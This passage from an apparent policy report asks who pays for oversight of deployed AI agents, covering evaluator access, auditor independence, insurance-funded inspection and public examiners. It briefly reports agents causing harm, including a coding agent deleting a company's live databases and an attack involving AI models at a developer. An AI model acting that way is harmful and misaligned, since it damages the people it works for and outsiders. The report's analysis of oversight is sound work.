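| METR at Anthropic | Internal systems, but no customer data, legally privileged material or model architecture | Anthropic can require narrow redactions, which METR may question in public |
| SecureBio at Anthropic | The chapter on chemical and biological weapons in a risk report | Needs Anthropic's approval |
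| Apollo Research at OpenAI | Selected models, training data and monitoring records | OpenAI can request redactions; a finding from a staff conversation needs OpenAI's confirmation or separate proof |
| Transluce at OpenAI | A handful of models, selected tests and records of past runs | OpenAI can request redactions; no results on models used only inside OpenAI |

OpenAI's terms fall well short of Altman's promise. Transluce says in *Announcing an Embedded Assessment Pilot with OpenAI* that its access is not comparable to an employee's. Sydney Von Arx, founder of the research group Nightingale, told NPR that only two of the four evaluators seemed able to talk to staff and that none could read the company's internal messages (*OpenAI announces new AI safety program; researchers worry it won't be enough*, 2026). OpenAI answered that no standards yet exist for such evaluations, that it expects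 to deepen the relationships, and that evaluators can ask to speak to staff it has not approved in advance.

Access to staff is important because employees can tell an evaluator where to look. In October, OpenAI dismissed three employees, saying they had broken its rules on sensitive information. Two of them believed they had lost their jobs over how they communicated with outside evaluators, according to CNBC's *AIs quiet safety gatekeepers are stepping into the spotlight* (2026), and one wrote that former colleagues were now afraid to speak. OpenAI disputed this. Whoever is right, worried employees are less likely to tell evaluators about problems.

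The restrictions may already be affecting results. On 4 December, EconoTimes' *Apollo Says OpenAI Limited Access During AI Safety Pilot* (2026) reported Apollo's complaint that OpenAI had narrowed the four-month project. Nightingale's researchers thought Apollo might be unable to reach a definite finding. Apollo Research's *A Pilot Towards Embedded Evaluations* (2026) had stressed the right to explain such limits publicly, and Apollo appears to be using it. That right can't replace the missing evidence, but it prevents a developer from presenting a restricted assessment as a finding that there are no problems.

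In *OpenAI Somewhat Embeds Good Evaluators*, Mowshowitz (2026) is glad that the programme has credible organisations doing valuable work that nobody forced OpenAI to allow. He also says the company has not kept its September pledge.

An earlier project at Anthropic shows that an outside evaluator with deep access can partly disagree with the developer in public. METR examined internal data and interviewed staff to find out how much AI was speeding up the company's own research. In its *Review of the "Risks from automated R&D" section in Anthropic's Risk Report* (2026), METR agreed that the risk of catastrophe from the models of mid-July was low, but thought it plausible that those models had already crossed the company's early-warning threshold.

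Readers have to take much of that on trust. METR's *Independent Assessment of AI R&D Acceleration at Anthropic in October 2026* (2026) discloses that Anthropic redacted most of the evidence METR had found most informative. Sam McCandlish, a co-founder of Anthropic, defended the redactions in a statement reprinted in ETV Bharat's *Anthropic Is Rapidly Accelerating AI Development Amid Slowdown Calls* (2026). He accepted that they make METR's work harder to check, but said the details would show other developers how to go faster. His argument is reasonable for research methods, but it would be much weaker for evidence about harm that a customer's agent had done to someone else.

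### When the audited firm chooses the auditor

An auditor who wants to be hired again has a reason to please the client. The best evidence of how much this can matter comes from a two-year field experiment on pollution audits in Gujarat, India, described in *Truth-telling by Third-party Auditors and the Response of Polluting Firms* (Duflo, Greenstone, Pande and Ryan, 2013). The state required certain industrial plants to have a private auditor measure their pollution every year, and each plant chose and paid its own auditor.

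The economists worked with the state's regulator and 473 plants. They picked about half of the plants at random for a new system:

- Each plant received a randomly assigned auditor instead of choosing one.
- A central pool paid the auditor a fixed fee.
- Other technicians repeated a random sample of about a fifth of the readings.
- In the second year, auditors earned more if their readings were accurate.

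Under the old system, auditors reported that 7% of plants exceeded the limit for particulate matter (fine dust and soot), when 59% actually did. Auditors under the new system were 80% less likely to pass a plant that should have failed. Plants under the new system then cut their emissions by 0.21 standard deviations compared with the other plants, and most of the reduction came from the worst polluters. The changes were introduced together, so the experiment can't show how much each one contributed.

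The lesson probably carries over to AI, because an evaluator who depends on a developer faces the same temptation as an auditor who depends on a factory. No comparable experiment has measured how often AI evaluators give in to it. The pressure may also come through access rather than fees. METR, in *How we recommend assessing risks of loss of control*, reports that it takes no payment for its risk assessments, although developers have supplied access and tokens. Transluce is taking no money from OpenAI for its project, though OpenAI covers the computing. A developer could still stop these organisations' work by withdrawing access. Paying them from a central pool wouldn't fix that if developers still decided who gets access.

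Other evaluators have closer commercial ties. Anthropic argues that an evaluator should not own shares in the company it assesses or depend on it financially. Yet Anthropic is paying Accenture directly for embedded evaluation, and the two firms have run a joint business group since announcing a partnership in December 2025. Accenture is large enough to survive without Anthropic's fee, but a harsh report could put its other work with Anthropic at risk. A group of evaluators has argued in an open letter that embedded evaluators shouldn't have other significant business with the companies they assess. Mowshowitz thinks Goodfire's arrangement looks much like contract work for OpenAI, whose own researchers are the main audience for the findings.

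Repeat checks would be harder to copy than random assignment. A technician can return to a chimney and measure the same pollutant against the same legal limit, but two competent, honest evaluators could disagree about the same AI model because they ran different tests. Repeat checks would work better for a narrower task, such as reading a random sample of agent records for specified kinds of harm. Repeating one in five of the audits in the running example would raise their annual cost from $1.5 million to $1.8 million, which is less than a cent and a half per task.

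Random assignment also requires enough auditors to choose from, and few organisations have experience comparable to that of METR, which is already working with both Anthropic and OpenAI. Gujarat also had the advantage that audits were compulsory and the regulator could punish the plants. Today, a developer that disliked its randomly assigned evaluator could leave the scheme.

### The proposals in *Frontier AI Auditing*

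*Frontier AI Auditing* (Brundage, Dreksler and colleagues, 2026) offers the most detailed plan for a better system. It proposes that outside auditors use confidential information to verify leading developers' safety and security claims and judge their practices against agreed standards. Some of the paper's many contributors work at METR, Apollo Research and Transluce, which would gain work and influence if developers adopted the plan. That is a reason to read the paper's case for more auditing with some care, though it hardly affects its suggested rules for keeping auditors honest.

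Those rules address several weaknesses in the current programmes. Auditors would have to disclose their financial relationships. People moving between a developer and an auditor would have to wait before working on an audit. Standard terms would stop a developer from shopping around for a lenient auditor. OpenAI's programme includes conflict disclosures and waiting periods, but OpenAI has negotiated different access and publication terms with each evaluator.

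Brundage and colleagues want auditors to have access to whatever their question requires, which may include a model's internal workings, training processes, decision records and interviews with staff. To protect trade secrets, a few members of the audit team could read the most sensitive documents on the developer's premises under a strict confidentiality agreement. AI systems could also summarise material that is too sensitive to share directly.

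Four proposed "AI Assurance Levels" rank audits by how much confidence their results deserve. At level 1, which corresponds to the best current practice, auditors rely heavily on what the developer provides. At level 2, the proposed near-term goal for the most advanced developers, auditors get more confidential information and take less on trust. At level 4, they could rule out serious deception by the developer. Nobody can yet carry out an audit at level 3 or 4.

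This kind of label would help anyone who relies on an audit. METR's team at Anthropic and SecureBio's review of one chapter are both called "independent evaluation", but they support very different conclusions.

To maintain quality, Brundage and colleagues propose a programme to accredit auditors. They also want a body that audits the auditors and can withdraw their accreditation, modelled on the board that supervises accounting firms in the United States. This would do some of the work that repeat readings did in Gujarat. The need is real even when evaluators are honest. The three researchers who investigated the Hugging Face attack had to leave much of the analysis to AI agents. As Mother Jones' *OpenAI's "independent assessment" doesn't look independent at all* (2026) recounts, one of them said that the agents' output was often wrong, overconfident or hard to understand. (The magazine's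 parent organisation is suing OpenAI.)

Funding is the least settled part of the plan. Brundage and colleagues call for urgent work on ways to pay auditors that make them less dependent on the firms they audit. They suggest that developers, philanthropists, investors and insurers pay for studies of how good audits are. Donors already support some evaluators, including METR, which announced in August 2026 that it had raised commitments of around $71 million in six months. Auditors funded by donations don't rely on their clients for income, but donors can lose interest, and funding one organisation does not create the pool of auditors that random assignment would need.

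### Checking the developer is not checking its agents

An auditor reviewing a developer's practices checks whether the company has good safeguards and uses them. The auditor might look at how quickly staff respond to alerts, who can switch a monitor off, and what tests a model must pass before release. Examining deployed agents means reading a sample of what they did for customers and looking for harm.

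Nearly all of the new outside work is of the first kind. OpenAI says its initial assessments cover models during training and internal use. METR's *Frontier Risk Report (February to March 2026)* likewise assesses whole companies, drawing on access to their most capable internal models and information on how they use and monitor AI themselves. Even METR's employee-like access at Anthropic excludes customer data, so the outsiders with the deepest access to a developer can't see what its customers' agents are doing.

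There are good reasons for this. The Hugging Face attack came from inside a developer, where the most capable models run first and no customer reviews their work. Customers also haven't agreed to let a non-profit read their files. But none of these assessments would detect the leaked address in this report's example, because it comes from an ordinary request to a released model on one firm's website.

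A developer can't tell how an agent will behave elsewhere just from knowing how the underlying model behaves in-house. Anthropic divides an agent into the model, the instructions and guardrails around it, the tools it can use and the environment it runs in. It warns that a well-trained model can still cause trouble if the other parts are badly set up. Customers control much of that setup. Anthropic also acknowledges that each developer tests its agents in its own way and that nobody independently verifies the results for things like resistance to planted instructions.

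Examining a sample of real work would fill this gap. The examination could start with customers who already let the developer use their records, though they may not resemble other customers. Brundage and colleagues come closest to providing for such an examination. They include harm to third parties among the risks an audit should cover, and they want automatic monitoring between periodic audits for services that change quickly. They also argue that a finding should lapse when the conditions behind it no longer hold.

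An independent evaluator can examine an agent without reading any customers' tasks, and in that case the detection rate for harm in ordinary work is still unknown.

### Why the money may stop

Competition on price will tend to remove the oversight that customers don't value. In the running example, the $16 million comes to about 77 cents a task: 20 cents for the monitor, 50 cents for people to answer alerts and 7 cents for audits. A customer who bears 5% of the harm gains only 30 cents a task from this oversight. If two developers sell equally good agents and one charges 77 cents more a task to cover oversight, the customer will choose the cheaper one.

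The careful developer could recover up to 30 cents from its customers and would have to pay the other 47 out of its profits. It may do so while it fears a scandal. If profits fall, it could cut the staff who answer the alerts and keep the monitor, which customers are willing to pay for. It could still truthfully advertise that AI monitors every action.

Some customers value oversight. Garner Health, a health technology company, made auto mode the default for all 550 of its employees, and Gusto adopted it because engineers had grown so tired of prompts that they were bypassing checks entirely. Both firms were solving their own problems, so their choices suggest a market for checks that protect customers and save them time, but give little reason to expect one for checks that protect third parties.

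A developer can also cut its spending on oversight without telling anyone. Anthropic chose to make the classifier free and could later decide to charge for it. Customers would notice a new charge on the bill, but they would be much less likely to notice if the company gave its investigators half as much time per alert. A developer can see every customer's failures, which protects it from mistaking luck for safety, but only while it keeps paying people to look for them.

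Public promises offer some protection because breaking them is embarrassing, but Anthropic's record shows how far they can change. In its 2023 Responsible Scaling Policy, a voluntary set of rules linking stronger models to stronger safeguards, the company promised to define the fourth level of safeguards before it reached the third. Obsolete's *Anthropic is Quietly Backpedalling on its Safety Commitments* reports that in May 2025 the company released a model under the third level without having completed everything it had promised for the fourth. Anthropic replied that an October 2024 revision had replaced the original commitment. It also said that its current policy did set capability thresholds for the fourth level, though these lacked the detailed warning tests in the first version.

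The February 2026 revision went further. Semafor reported at the time that Anthropic had dropped its pledge to pause development if it lacked adequate safeguards, and would no longer pause unless it had a significant lead over its competitors. A company can have honest reasons for such a change, since pausing alone may hand the lead to a less careful rival. But the same reasons could justify cutting an oversight budget that rivals don't match. About two months after Altman promised employee-like access, OpenAI announced something narrower.

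A promise to monitor agents is more useful if outsiders can tell when the developer has broken it. "We monitor our agents" is nearly impossible to break, because even a little monitoring satisfies it. A developer could instead commit to publishing the share of agent tasks it monitors, the number of alerts that people investigate, the detection rate on planted failures and the date of the last outside test. It could also promise to give notice before scaling back any of this work. Customers and journalists could then see a cut when it happened, although no one could force the developer to reverse it.

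### Models that customers run themselves

All of this assumes that the agent's requests pass through the developer's systems, which may not be true with an open-weight model. The developer publishes the model's weights, the numbers it learned in training, and anyone can download them and run the model on their own machines. When a customer does this, the developer can't see the agent's requests, block its actions or withdraw a version that turns out to be dangerous. The developer may also earn nothing from the customer's use, so it has less revenue at stake and less money for oversight.

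A cloud company that hosts the model could run a monitor and spread the cost over its customers, much as a developer does. It would face the same price competition, from hosts that offer the same model without a monitor. A firm that runs the model on its own machines has to arrange its own monitoring. If a developer or a charity gave it a free monitor to run beside the agent, the firm would avoid the cost of building one. It would still have to pay for computing and staff, and it could switch the monitor off at any time.

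Like the other customers in the running example, such a firm would have reason to run the monitor but not to pay people to investigate its alerts. It also could not contribute to the shared audit unless it kept records and agreed to hand some over.

Open weights do make one kind of oversight easier, because an evaluator can download the model and test it without asking permission. METR has assessed models from the Chinese developers DeepSeek and Qwen this way, and lists those assessments as having had no company involvement. No developer could redact the findings or choose the evaluator. But METR tested only the models. Outsiders can't see what a firm's own agent does with its tools and data until the firm shares its records or someone outside is harmed and traces the cause.

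## When the insurer pays

A firm can insure itself against the harm its agent does, even if it runs the model on its own machines, where the developer can't see what the agent does. The insurer loses money when the agent fails, so it has a reason to examine the agent. Customers still pay for the examination through their premiums, but the insurer can spread the cost over all of them. It also sees claims from many firms that would never share that information with each other.

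### From the first test to renewal

Trout, Koyejo and colleagues (2026), in *Underwriting the Agent Economy*, explain how this could work. The lead author works for the Artificial Intelligence Underwriting Company (AIUC), an insurance start-up that would gain from a larger market. The process they describe has five steps:

1. The firm tells the insurer what its agent can do without approval, who is responsible for it and how often people overrule it.
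2. The insurer, or a testing company, tries the agent on realistic tasks to estimate how often it fails. It also attacks the agent to find out how bad a failure could be.
3. The insurer sets conditions, such as keeping logs, limiting the agent's access or handing certain decisions to a person.
4. The insurer sets a price that reflects the risk.
5. It repeats the tests, perhaps every quarter, and gives the firm time to fix any faults. A firm that doesn't fix them may face a higher premium or lose its cover.

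If the agent causes harm, the logs help the insurer check whether the firm kept to the conditions. If it didn't, the insurer may refuse to pay.

Trout and colleagues also give a rough formula for the price:

premium = (cost of a failure × chance of failure per task × number of tasks × adjustments) / (1 − profit margin)

The premium adjustments account for the agent's design and safeguards, the customer's industry and the risk of many claims at once. In the running example, a firm gives its agent 20,800 tasks a year, and one task in 100,000 causes $1 million of harm. The firm has to pay 5% of that, or $50,000 per failure, so its expected claims are $10,400 a year. With a profit margin of 20% and no adjustments, the premium is $13,000.

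### When a discount keeps spot checks going

Insurance can weaken a customer's reason to check an agent's work, because the insurer pays for failures that a check would have caught. The insurer can restore that reason by charging careful customers less. CSIS's *The Insurance Industry’s Retreat from AI Threatens to Slow Innovation and Adoption* describes the best case, in which firms adopt safer practices to get lower premiums, and those practices then become standard and cheaper.

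Suppose the firm checks 20 of its 400 tasks a week. The checks also catch everyday errors, which are too small to claim for. At an everyday error rate of 1%, the checks still cost the firm about $2,700 a year more than they save. The firm will therefore keep checking only if the discount is more than $2,700 a year, or about 21% of the premium.

Insurers have offered discounts of that size. Trout and colleagues report that cyber insurers offer up to 25% for excellent security, and nuclear insurers have offered up to about 40%. But the insurer can afford the discount only if the checks reduce claims by at least as much.

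Checking 5% of tasks and noticing 60% of the failures in them prevents only 3% of failures, which saves the insurer about $310. Any further saving has to come from early warning. If everyday errors tend to become more common before a serious failure, spot checks might cut claims by 30%, or $3,120. The insurer could then offer a $3,000 discount, and both sides would gain. If the checks cut claims by only 10%, the insurer could offer at most $1,040, and the firm would stop checking.

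Liability matters more than the size of the discount. If the firm had to pay for half of the harm instead of 5%, each check would save the insurer $3 in claims and the firm $2.40 in everyday errors. The total of $5.40 is more than the $5 a check costs, so reviewing every task would save money.

An insurer that covered all 1,000 firms in the example would stop each firm from waiting for the others to pay for a shared audit. But as long as firms are liable for only 5% of the harm, the $16 million oversight package would save that insurer only about $6.2 million in claims, so the insurer would pay for at most the cheaper parts.

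The insurer also has to know that the checks take place, because a firm could accept the discount and then approve its sample without reading it. Trout and colleagues suggest that developers and cloud companies could send insurers data on customers' agents, including whether human approval steps are working as designed. The insurer could use this data to spot missing approvals, but it would need planted faults to detect careless ones.

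### What boiler inspectors achieved

Insurers have paid for inspection before. After a disastrous explosion in 1854, steam users in Manchester founded an association to inspect boilers. It offered no insurance at first, and a company that combined inspection with insurance followed in 1859. The Hartford Steam Boiler Inspection and Insurance Company brought the idea to the United States in 1866. Munich Re, which now owns Hartford, says in its company history that the founders put safety first and saw insurance as an incentive to inspect.

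The best figures come from Fitch's *Some Distinctive Features of Steam Boiler Underwriting*, written for the industry's fiftieth anniversary in America. Insurers spent about half of all premium income on inspection. Over ten years, inspectors found almost 1.7 million defects, slightly more than 10% of them dangerous. Fitch reported that inspection reduced losses relative to premiums, and warned that an insurer that cut inspection spending heavily risked a disproportionate rise in claims.

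Fitch's defect counts are strong evidence that inspectors did real work. They don't show how many explosions the inspectors prevented, because he did not compare similar boilers with and without insurance. Locomotive boilers, most of them uninsured, had a very poor record, but they also worked under harsher conditions than boilers in factory basements. They seemed to explode less often after a federal commission began to regulate their design and inspection, which suggests that inspection matters more than who arranges it.

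Boilers also suited insurers better than agents do. An inspector could find corrosion before it caused an explosion, and once a boiler passed inspection, its manufacturer could not change it overnight with an update, as a developer can change an agent. The owner also stood to lose the factory in an explosion.

If AI insurers also spent half of their premiums on inspection, the premium from the firm in the example would provide $6,500 a year for it. That would cover the firm's share of the audits and the more expensive monitor, leaving $840 towards the $10,400 cost of having people look into alerts. Claims would have to fall by more than a third for the premium to cover both claims and inspection.

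### What cyber insurance changed

Cyber insurance, which covers losses from hacking and data breaches, is a harder test because the threat changes quickly and much of it is hidden. Early cyber insurers relied on annual questionnaires, but customers often answered them wrongly and the answers soon went out of date. Many insurers now scan customers' systems continuously and warn them of weaknesses.

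Trout and colleagues argue that this works. They compare loss ratios, the share of premiums that goes on claims, at the 20 largest American cyber insurance groups. The quarter of groups with the lowest ratios averaged 29%. The gap between them and the quarter with the highest ratios widened from 53 percentage points in 2019 to 74 in 2020, when ransomware attacks surged. Trout and colleagues also cite a German survey in which, over four years, cyber losses grew by about 70% among insured firms and by 250% across the economy.

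These figures fit the claim that good insurers prevent losses, but they are far from proving it. An insurer can lower its loss ratio by charging more, or by accepting only customers who were already careful, without making anybody safer. The German firms that bought insurance may have been more careful from the start. Trout and colleagues acknowledge that scholars generally doubt that cyber insurance improves security. One reason is that criminals may attack more often if they expect an insurer to pay.

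Competition for customers can discourage insurers from setting strict standards. They were slow to require multi-factor authentication, a login method that asks for a second proof of identity, such as a code from a phone, even though it is cheap and effective. Insurers gained more power to set conditions after ransomware claims drove up premiums in 2020 and 2021, and they now broadly agree on minimum controls of this kind.

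Cyber insurers seem able to get customers to adopt a cheap, familiar protection once claims become costly. It is much less clear whether they can find unfamiliar dangers or persuade customers to keep expensive human checks. Insurance also covers only a small part of the damage, on average 28% of an insured business's loss from a breach and at most about 10% of cyber losses across the economy.

### What policies cover in late 2026

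Most insurers exposed to harm from AI have not examined the agents involved. PYMNTS's *Insurance Industry May Be Unprepared for Agentic AI Risks* (2026) reports AIUC's finding that over 90% of insurers' AI exposure is "silent", meaning it sits in ordinary policies that neither mention nor exclude AI. The insurance broker Aon gives the same figure, though Aon staff contributed to AIUC's paper. Some people in the industry call AIUC's warnings overblown and part of a campaign to sell new policies.

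Silent cover works poorly for oversight because the insurer may have to pay for an agent's mistakes without having asked about the agent. Many insurers are responding by excluding AI. In January 2026 the Insurance Services Office (ISO), which writes standard policy wording for much of the American market, introduced three optional exclusions for general liability policies. National Law Review explains what each removes from coverage. The table adds the other main kinds of policy and what each means for inspection.

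| Policy wording | Effect on cover | Insurer's reason to examine the agent |
|---|---|---|
| CG 40 47 | Excludes injury, property damage, and personal and advertising injury (such as defamation) arising from generative AI | None under this policy |
| CG 40 48 | Excludes only personal and advertising injury | Physical injury and property damage only |
| CG 35 08 | Excludes injury and property damage from a firm's products and completed work | Only harm that the policy still covers |
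| "Absolute" exclusion | Excludes any claim connected with AI | None |
| Cyber policy that affirms AI cover | Covers security failures and some fraud involving AI, often up to a low limit | Some, up to that limit |
| Specialist AI policy | Covers named failures, such as false output or an agent exceeding its authority | Strongest, within the policy's terms |

ISO's wording defines generative AI as a trained system that can create content or responses, including code, so it would probably apply to most agents. Verisk, which owns ISO, is considering a separate exclusion for agents. Absolute exclusions are broader. The version from the insurer Berkley applies to the use of AI by "any person or entity", not only by the customer. According to another article in National Law Review, an insurer relying on such wording may not need to show that AI was the only cause of the loss.

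Insurers don't always use these exclusions. AI Central's *The coverage gap* reports that AIG asked regulators for permission to exclude AI but said it had no immediate plans to do so. Marsh, the largest insurance broker, wrote to insurers that excluding AI would be a "backward step" and said it would advise clients to look elsewhere. Marsh has an interest in opposing exclusions because it makes money by arranging cover, but its threat still gives insurers a commercial reason not to use them.

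Cyber insurers are moving towards covering AI losses explicitly, but their policies may still pay little or nothing when an agent causes the loss. Infosecurity Magazine's *When AI Causes the Loss, Which Insurance Policy Actually Pays?* (2026) warns that a policy with a $5 million limit might pay only $500,000 for an AI claim. It also describes a coding agent that deleted the live databases of a company called PocketOS in nine seconds. The agent used valid credentials and there was no attacker, so a cyber policy written for break-ins might pay nothing.

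### What the specialists examine

Newsmax reports that Armilla, a specialist insurer, tests clients' models for weaknesses and compares their risk management with international standards before agreeing to insure them. It avoids medical diagnosis and mental health applications altogether. The article mentions no checks after a policy starts.

Munich Re insures against errors by AI models for up to $50 million. Hindustan Times' *AI runs into its next big obstacle* reports that insurers often base AI policies on simulations that estimate how likely errors are, which amounts to an audit of the technology. The article does not say whether Munich Re or Testudo, a British AI insurer affiliated with Lloyd's of London, repeats these simulations while a policy is in force.

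AIUC has made the clearest commitment to keep checking agents. A firm can hold a certificate under its standard, AIUC-1, only if the firm's agent reaches set scores in quarterly tests. AIUC also revises the standard every quarter, so the tests can include new methods of attack. The company has an interest in the standard's success, but an insurer that relies on the certificate will lose money if the tests are too easy, while a hired auditor usually has less at stake.

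These tests cover some of what developers' in-house evaluators miss. They can cover an agent with the tools, permissions and instructions a particular customer has given it, but not its behaviour in real work.

Newer policies may give insurers more reason to care about human approval and who gives it, because they could have to pay when it is missing. National Law Review's *Affirmative AI Insurance Continues to Grow as AI Agents Create New Risks* describes a policy from the insurer Cowbell, available to small and medium-sized American businesses from January 2027. It is designed to cover losses and outside claims when an agent exceeds its authority or acts without a required approval.

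Hartford Steam Boiler, the old boiler inspector, launched an AI liability policy for small businesses in March 2026. AI Central's account describes the harms the policy insures, such as injuries caused by AI-controlled equipment, but doesn't mention inspections.

### Why insurers hold back

Insurers have few past losses from agents to learn from, though that is changing. Risk & Insurance's *Traditional Insurance Leaves Enterprises Exposed as AI Liability Claims Surge* (2026) reports that American lawsuits over generative AI grew by 978% between 2021 and 2025. But agents change so quickly that claims from two years ago may be little help in predicting next year's.

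Tests can replace some of that history, but not for rare failures. If an insurer ran 3,000 tests on the agent in the example and found no failures, it could conclude only that the failure rate was probably below 1 in 1,000. At that rate, the insurer would expect $1.04 million in claims a year, a hundred times the true figure. A cautious insurer would charge far too much or refuse to cover the worst failures.

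Insurers may still be able to estimate the risk. Trout and colleagues note that early nuclear insurers, with very little data, estimated one serious incident per 400 reactor-years, which later proved roughly right. A government report from the same period estimated one per 20,000 reactor-years.

Even with a good estimate of the failure rate, insurers risk one fault hitting many customers at once. In the example, the insurer of all 1,000 firms expects about 208 claims a year, costing $10.4 million. If the failures are independent, the bill will be between about $9 million and $12 million in 19 years out of 20. But if a faulty model update causes one failure at every firm, the insurer will owe $50 million, nearly four times its annual premiums.

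Kevin Kalinich of Aon told the Financial Times that insurers could absorb a loss of $400 million or $500 million at one company, but not thousands of simultaneous claims caused by a fault in a widely used model. This fear is realistic because three developers supply the models behind more than 80% of business deployments.

For now, Trout and colleagues recommend that insurers exclude losses caused by faults in the underlying model. This protects insurers, but it also gives them much less reason to look for model faults that no single customer can detect, because insurers fund oversight only to reduce losses they cover. They would still have reason to examine how a customer set up an agent.

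The exclusion also gives customers a reason to keep poor logs, unless the policy requires good ones. To apply the exclusion, an insurer needs records that show whether the model or the customer's setup caused the harm. If the records show that the model did, the customer may lose its claim.

Other conditions can backfire in a similar way. David Sacks, a venture capitalist on a White House AI task force, suggested that insurers could sometimes deny cover to a company's directors over a safety problem that staff had reported internally. This would give directors a reason to fix problems, but also to discourage staff from reporting them.

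Low coverage limits further reduce what an insurer will spend on oversight. If a policy is capped at $50 million, the insurer saves nothing by preventing losses above that amount. The largest AI companies would buy billions of dollars of cover, but Testudo's chief executive, George Lewin-Smith, says it "just doesn't exist on planet Earth".

Some harm never leads to a claim, because victims such as the website visitor whose address leaked may never learn what caused it. The insurer gains nothing by preventing such harm unless the same check also prevents harm that people can claim for.

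### Compulsory insurance

If insurance is voluntary, careful firms may decide that it costs too much and drop it, while careless ones keep it. Claims then rise, premiums follow, and more careful firms drop out. A legal requirement to insure would stop this, and would also reach small firms that could cause far more harm than they could pay for. A firm with $1 million in assets has little financial reason to prevent a $10 million loss rather than a $1 million one, but an insurer that covers the full amount has a reason to prevent the larger loss.

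Workers' compensation insurance is an encouraging precedent. In the early twentieth century, American states clarified employers' liability for injuries and made this insurance compulsory. Insurers sent inspectors and safety engineers into factories, and injury rates fell by half between 1926 and 1945. Trout and colleagues attribute the drop to better technology and safety practices. Insurers helped spread both, but some of the improvement would probably have happened without them.

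Compulsory insurance would work less well if firms bought the cheapest policy from the insurer that inspected least. A law would have to set minimum standards for inspection as well as for cover. It would also have to forbid insurers to exclude model faults, or find another way to insure them, because otherwise every firm could comply while the shared faults stayed uncovered. If the law required more cover than insurers were willing to sell, it would in effect ban the agents concerned.

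Developers could insure one another against the largest losses. After the 1979 accident at the Three Mile Island nuclear plant, American nuclear operators founded an institute that inspected plants and collected incident reports, with support from an insurer they jointly owned. Safer plants paid lower premiums, and serious incidents declined sharply. Each member of such a pool pays for the others' accidents, so it has a reason to want the other members inspected. AI developers would find it harder than nuclear operators did to let rivals' inspectors in, and a pool with only a few large members could struggle to pay for a disaster at one of them.

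### A government backstop

Trout and colleagues expect governments to provide most of the money for the very largest losses. They think private insurers could provide limited cover for disasters costing up to about $50 billion, but almost none beyond that. A government's promise to pay losses above a set amount is called a backstop.

The case for a government backstop rests partly on the aftermath of the attacks of 11 September 2001. Insurers withdrew terrorism cover, which stopped construction projects and grounded aircraft until governments stepped in. A backstop could also encourage private insurers to offer higher limits, because they would know the most they could lose.

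The main objection is that a firm has less reason to prevent a loss if taxpayers will pay for it. Suppose that an agent could cause a $1 billion disaster, and that better oversight would cut the yearly chance of it from 2% to 1%. The oversight prevents an average loss of $10 million a year. How much each party saves depends on who pays after a disaster:

| Arrangement | Insurer's saving | Developer's saving | Government's saving |
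|---|---|---|---|
| $50 million of insurance; the developer pays the rest | $0.5 million | $9.5 million | None |
| $50 million of insurance; the government pays the rest | $0.5 million | None | $9.5 million |
| $200 million of insurance; the government pays the rest | $2 million | None | $8 million |

The objection is strongest for a rich developer that would otherwise have to pay for the disaster itself. It is weaker for a firm that would go bankrupt and leave the victims to bear the loss, because that firm would have ignored most of the loss anyway. The backstop also need not weaken the insurer's incentive to inspect. If the insurer quadruples its coverage limit because of the backstop, its saving from oversight quadruples too.

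A government could preserve more of the developer's incentive to prevent losses by making the developer pay a share of every loss, however large, and by charging for the backstop according to risk. It could also refuse to cover uninspected agents. But to set a fair charge or judge an inspection, the government would need people who know how to examine the agents, and those people would need access to them.

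## When government pays or orders others to pay

A government can get agents examined in four ways. It can employ examiners and pay them from taxes or from a fee on the industry. It can also order developers to hire auditors, or order customers to keep people in charge of their agents. These options differ in who ends up paying and in what damage a shortage of money does.

| Arrangement | Who bears the cost in the end | What happens when budgets tighten |
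|---|---|---|
| A public body examines agents, paid from taxes | Taxpayers, including those who never use an agent | Examiners compete with hospitals and schools for money, and cutting them does no visible harm at first |
| A public body examines agents, paid by industry fees | Customers or developers' owners, depending on how the fee works | The work can continue, but the firms that pay may press for lower fees |
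| Developers must buy audits | Customers or developers' owners | Audits continue, but developers look for cheaper auditors and a narrower scope |
| Customers must keep people in charge | Customers and the people who buy from them | The overseer keeps the job but has less time for each task |

How much of the cost developers pass on to customers depends on how the government charges them. In the running example, oversight cost 77 cents a task. If every developer had to pay that for each task, prices would probably rise by nearly as much. A flat yearly charge doesn't make an additional task more expensive, so developers would have less reason to raise prices and their owners would bear more of the cost.

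A legal duty also stops rivals from undercutting a careful developer by skipping oversight. Customers in the example would pay 47 cents more per task than they save, and that money would protect other people from an average loss of $5.70.

### Public examiners

The UK AI Security Institute, part of the British government's technology department, tests advanced models for dangerous capabilities such as hacking and help with biological weapons. In 2025 it reported a budget of £66 million a year and more than 100 technical staff. Although large for model testing, that budget would pay for only about 17 million checks of agents' work at $5 each, fewer than the 20.8 million tasks that the 1,000 firms in the example give their agents each year. A public body would therefore also have to rely on samples and monitors.

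The institute needs developers' consent to access unreleased models. The EU AI Office, which enforces Europe's rules on general-purpose models, has stronger powers. It can demand documents and evaluate a model itself, and its parent body, the European Commission, can fine the developer. In 2025 the Commission said the office had more than 125 staff, but that includes lawyers, economists and administrators. Neither organisation's figures show how much, if anything, it spends on checking the routine work of deployed agents.

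Independent examination can also require a lot of computing. *California is deciding who may verify AI* reports that METR's investigation of the Hugging Face attack used about $400,000 of API credits, which OpenAI provided free. METR used the credits to run a model from the same family as one that had taken part in the attack. A public body that didn't want to depend on such gifts would need to budget for the computing. If it also wanted an independent tool, it would need to budget for a model from another developer.

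Tax funding is only as secure as the agency that receives it. *Administrative Law's Fourth Settlement* (Caputo, 2026) describes the US government as cutting its expert staff while quickly adopting AI. In June 2026 the Supreme Court ended a 90-year-old rule that had let Congress protect the heads of expert agencies from being fired by the president. An examiner whose boss can be fired at will may hesitate to publish a finding that embarrasses a company the government favours.

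The government is also a large customer. Caputo cites an official count of 3,611 uses of AI in federal agencies, 445 of them "high-impact". Those agencies may stop reviewing for the same reasons as private firms. Caputo proposes that each agency keep a file on every AI system it uses, covering its purpose, tests, monitoring and versions. A significant change to the model would trigger a new legal process, and courts would defer to agencies that had audited their systems to a set standard. The proposal would get some of the government's routine work examined, but it would not cover private firms.

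A government can also set conditions as a buyer, without passing a law that applies to everyone. Brundage and colleagues recommend that governments require audits of the developers they buy from, with stricter rules for uses such as health and defence. Developers that also sell to private firms might then apply the same safeguards to those sales. But an agency under pressure to save money could drop the audit requirement from its next contract.

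### What drug companies' fees paid for

American drug regulation shows how industry fees can work. In the early 1990s the Food and Drug Administration (FDA) had too few reviewers, and companies waited a long time for decisions on new medicines. Under the Prescription Drug User Fee Act of 1992, companies began paying fees to the agency. The fee for a full application with clinical data is now more than $4 million. The FDA hired hundreds of reviewers and reached decisions much faster.

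To keep fees from replacing taxpayers' money instead of adding to it, Congress also lets the FDA collect them only if its ordinary funding stays above a set floor. A fee for AI oversight would need a similar rule. Otherwise, a government short of money could withdraw its own contribution and leave total funding unchanged.

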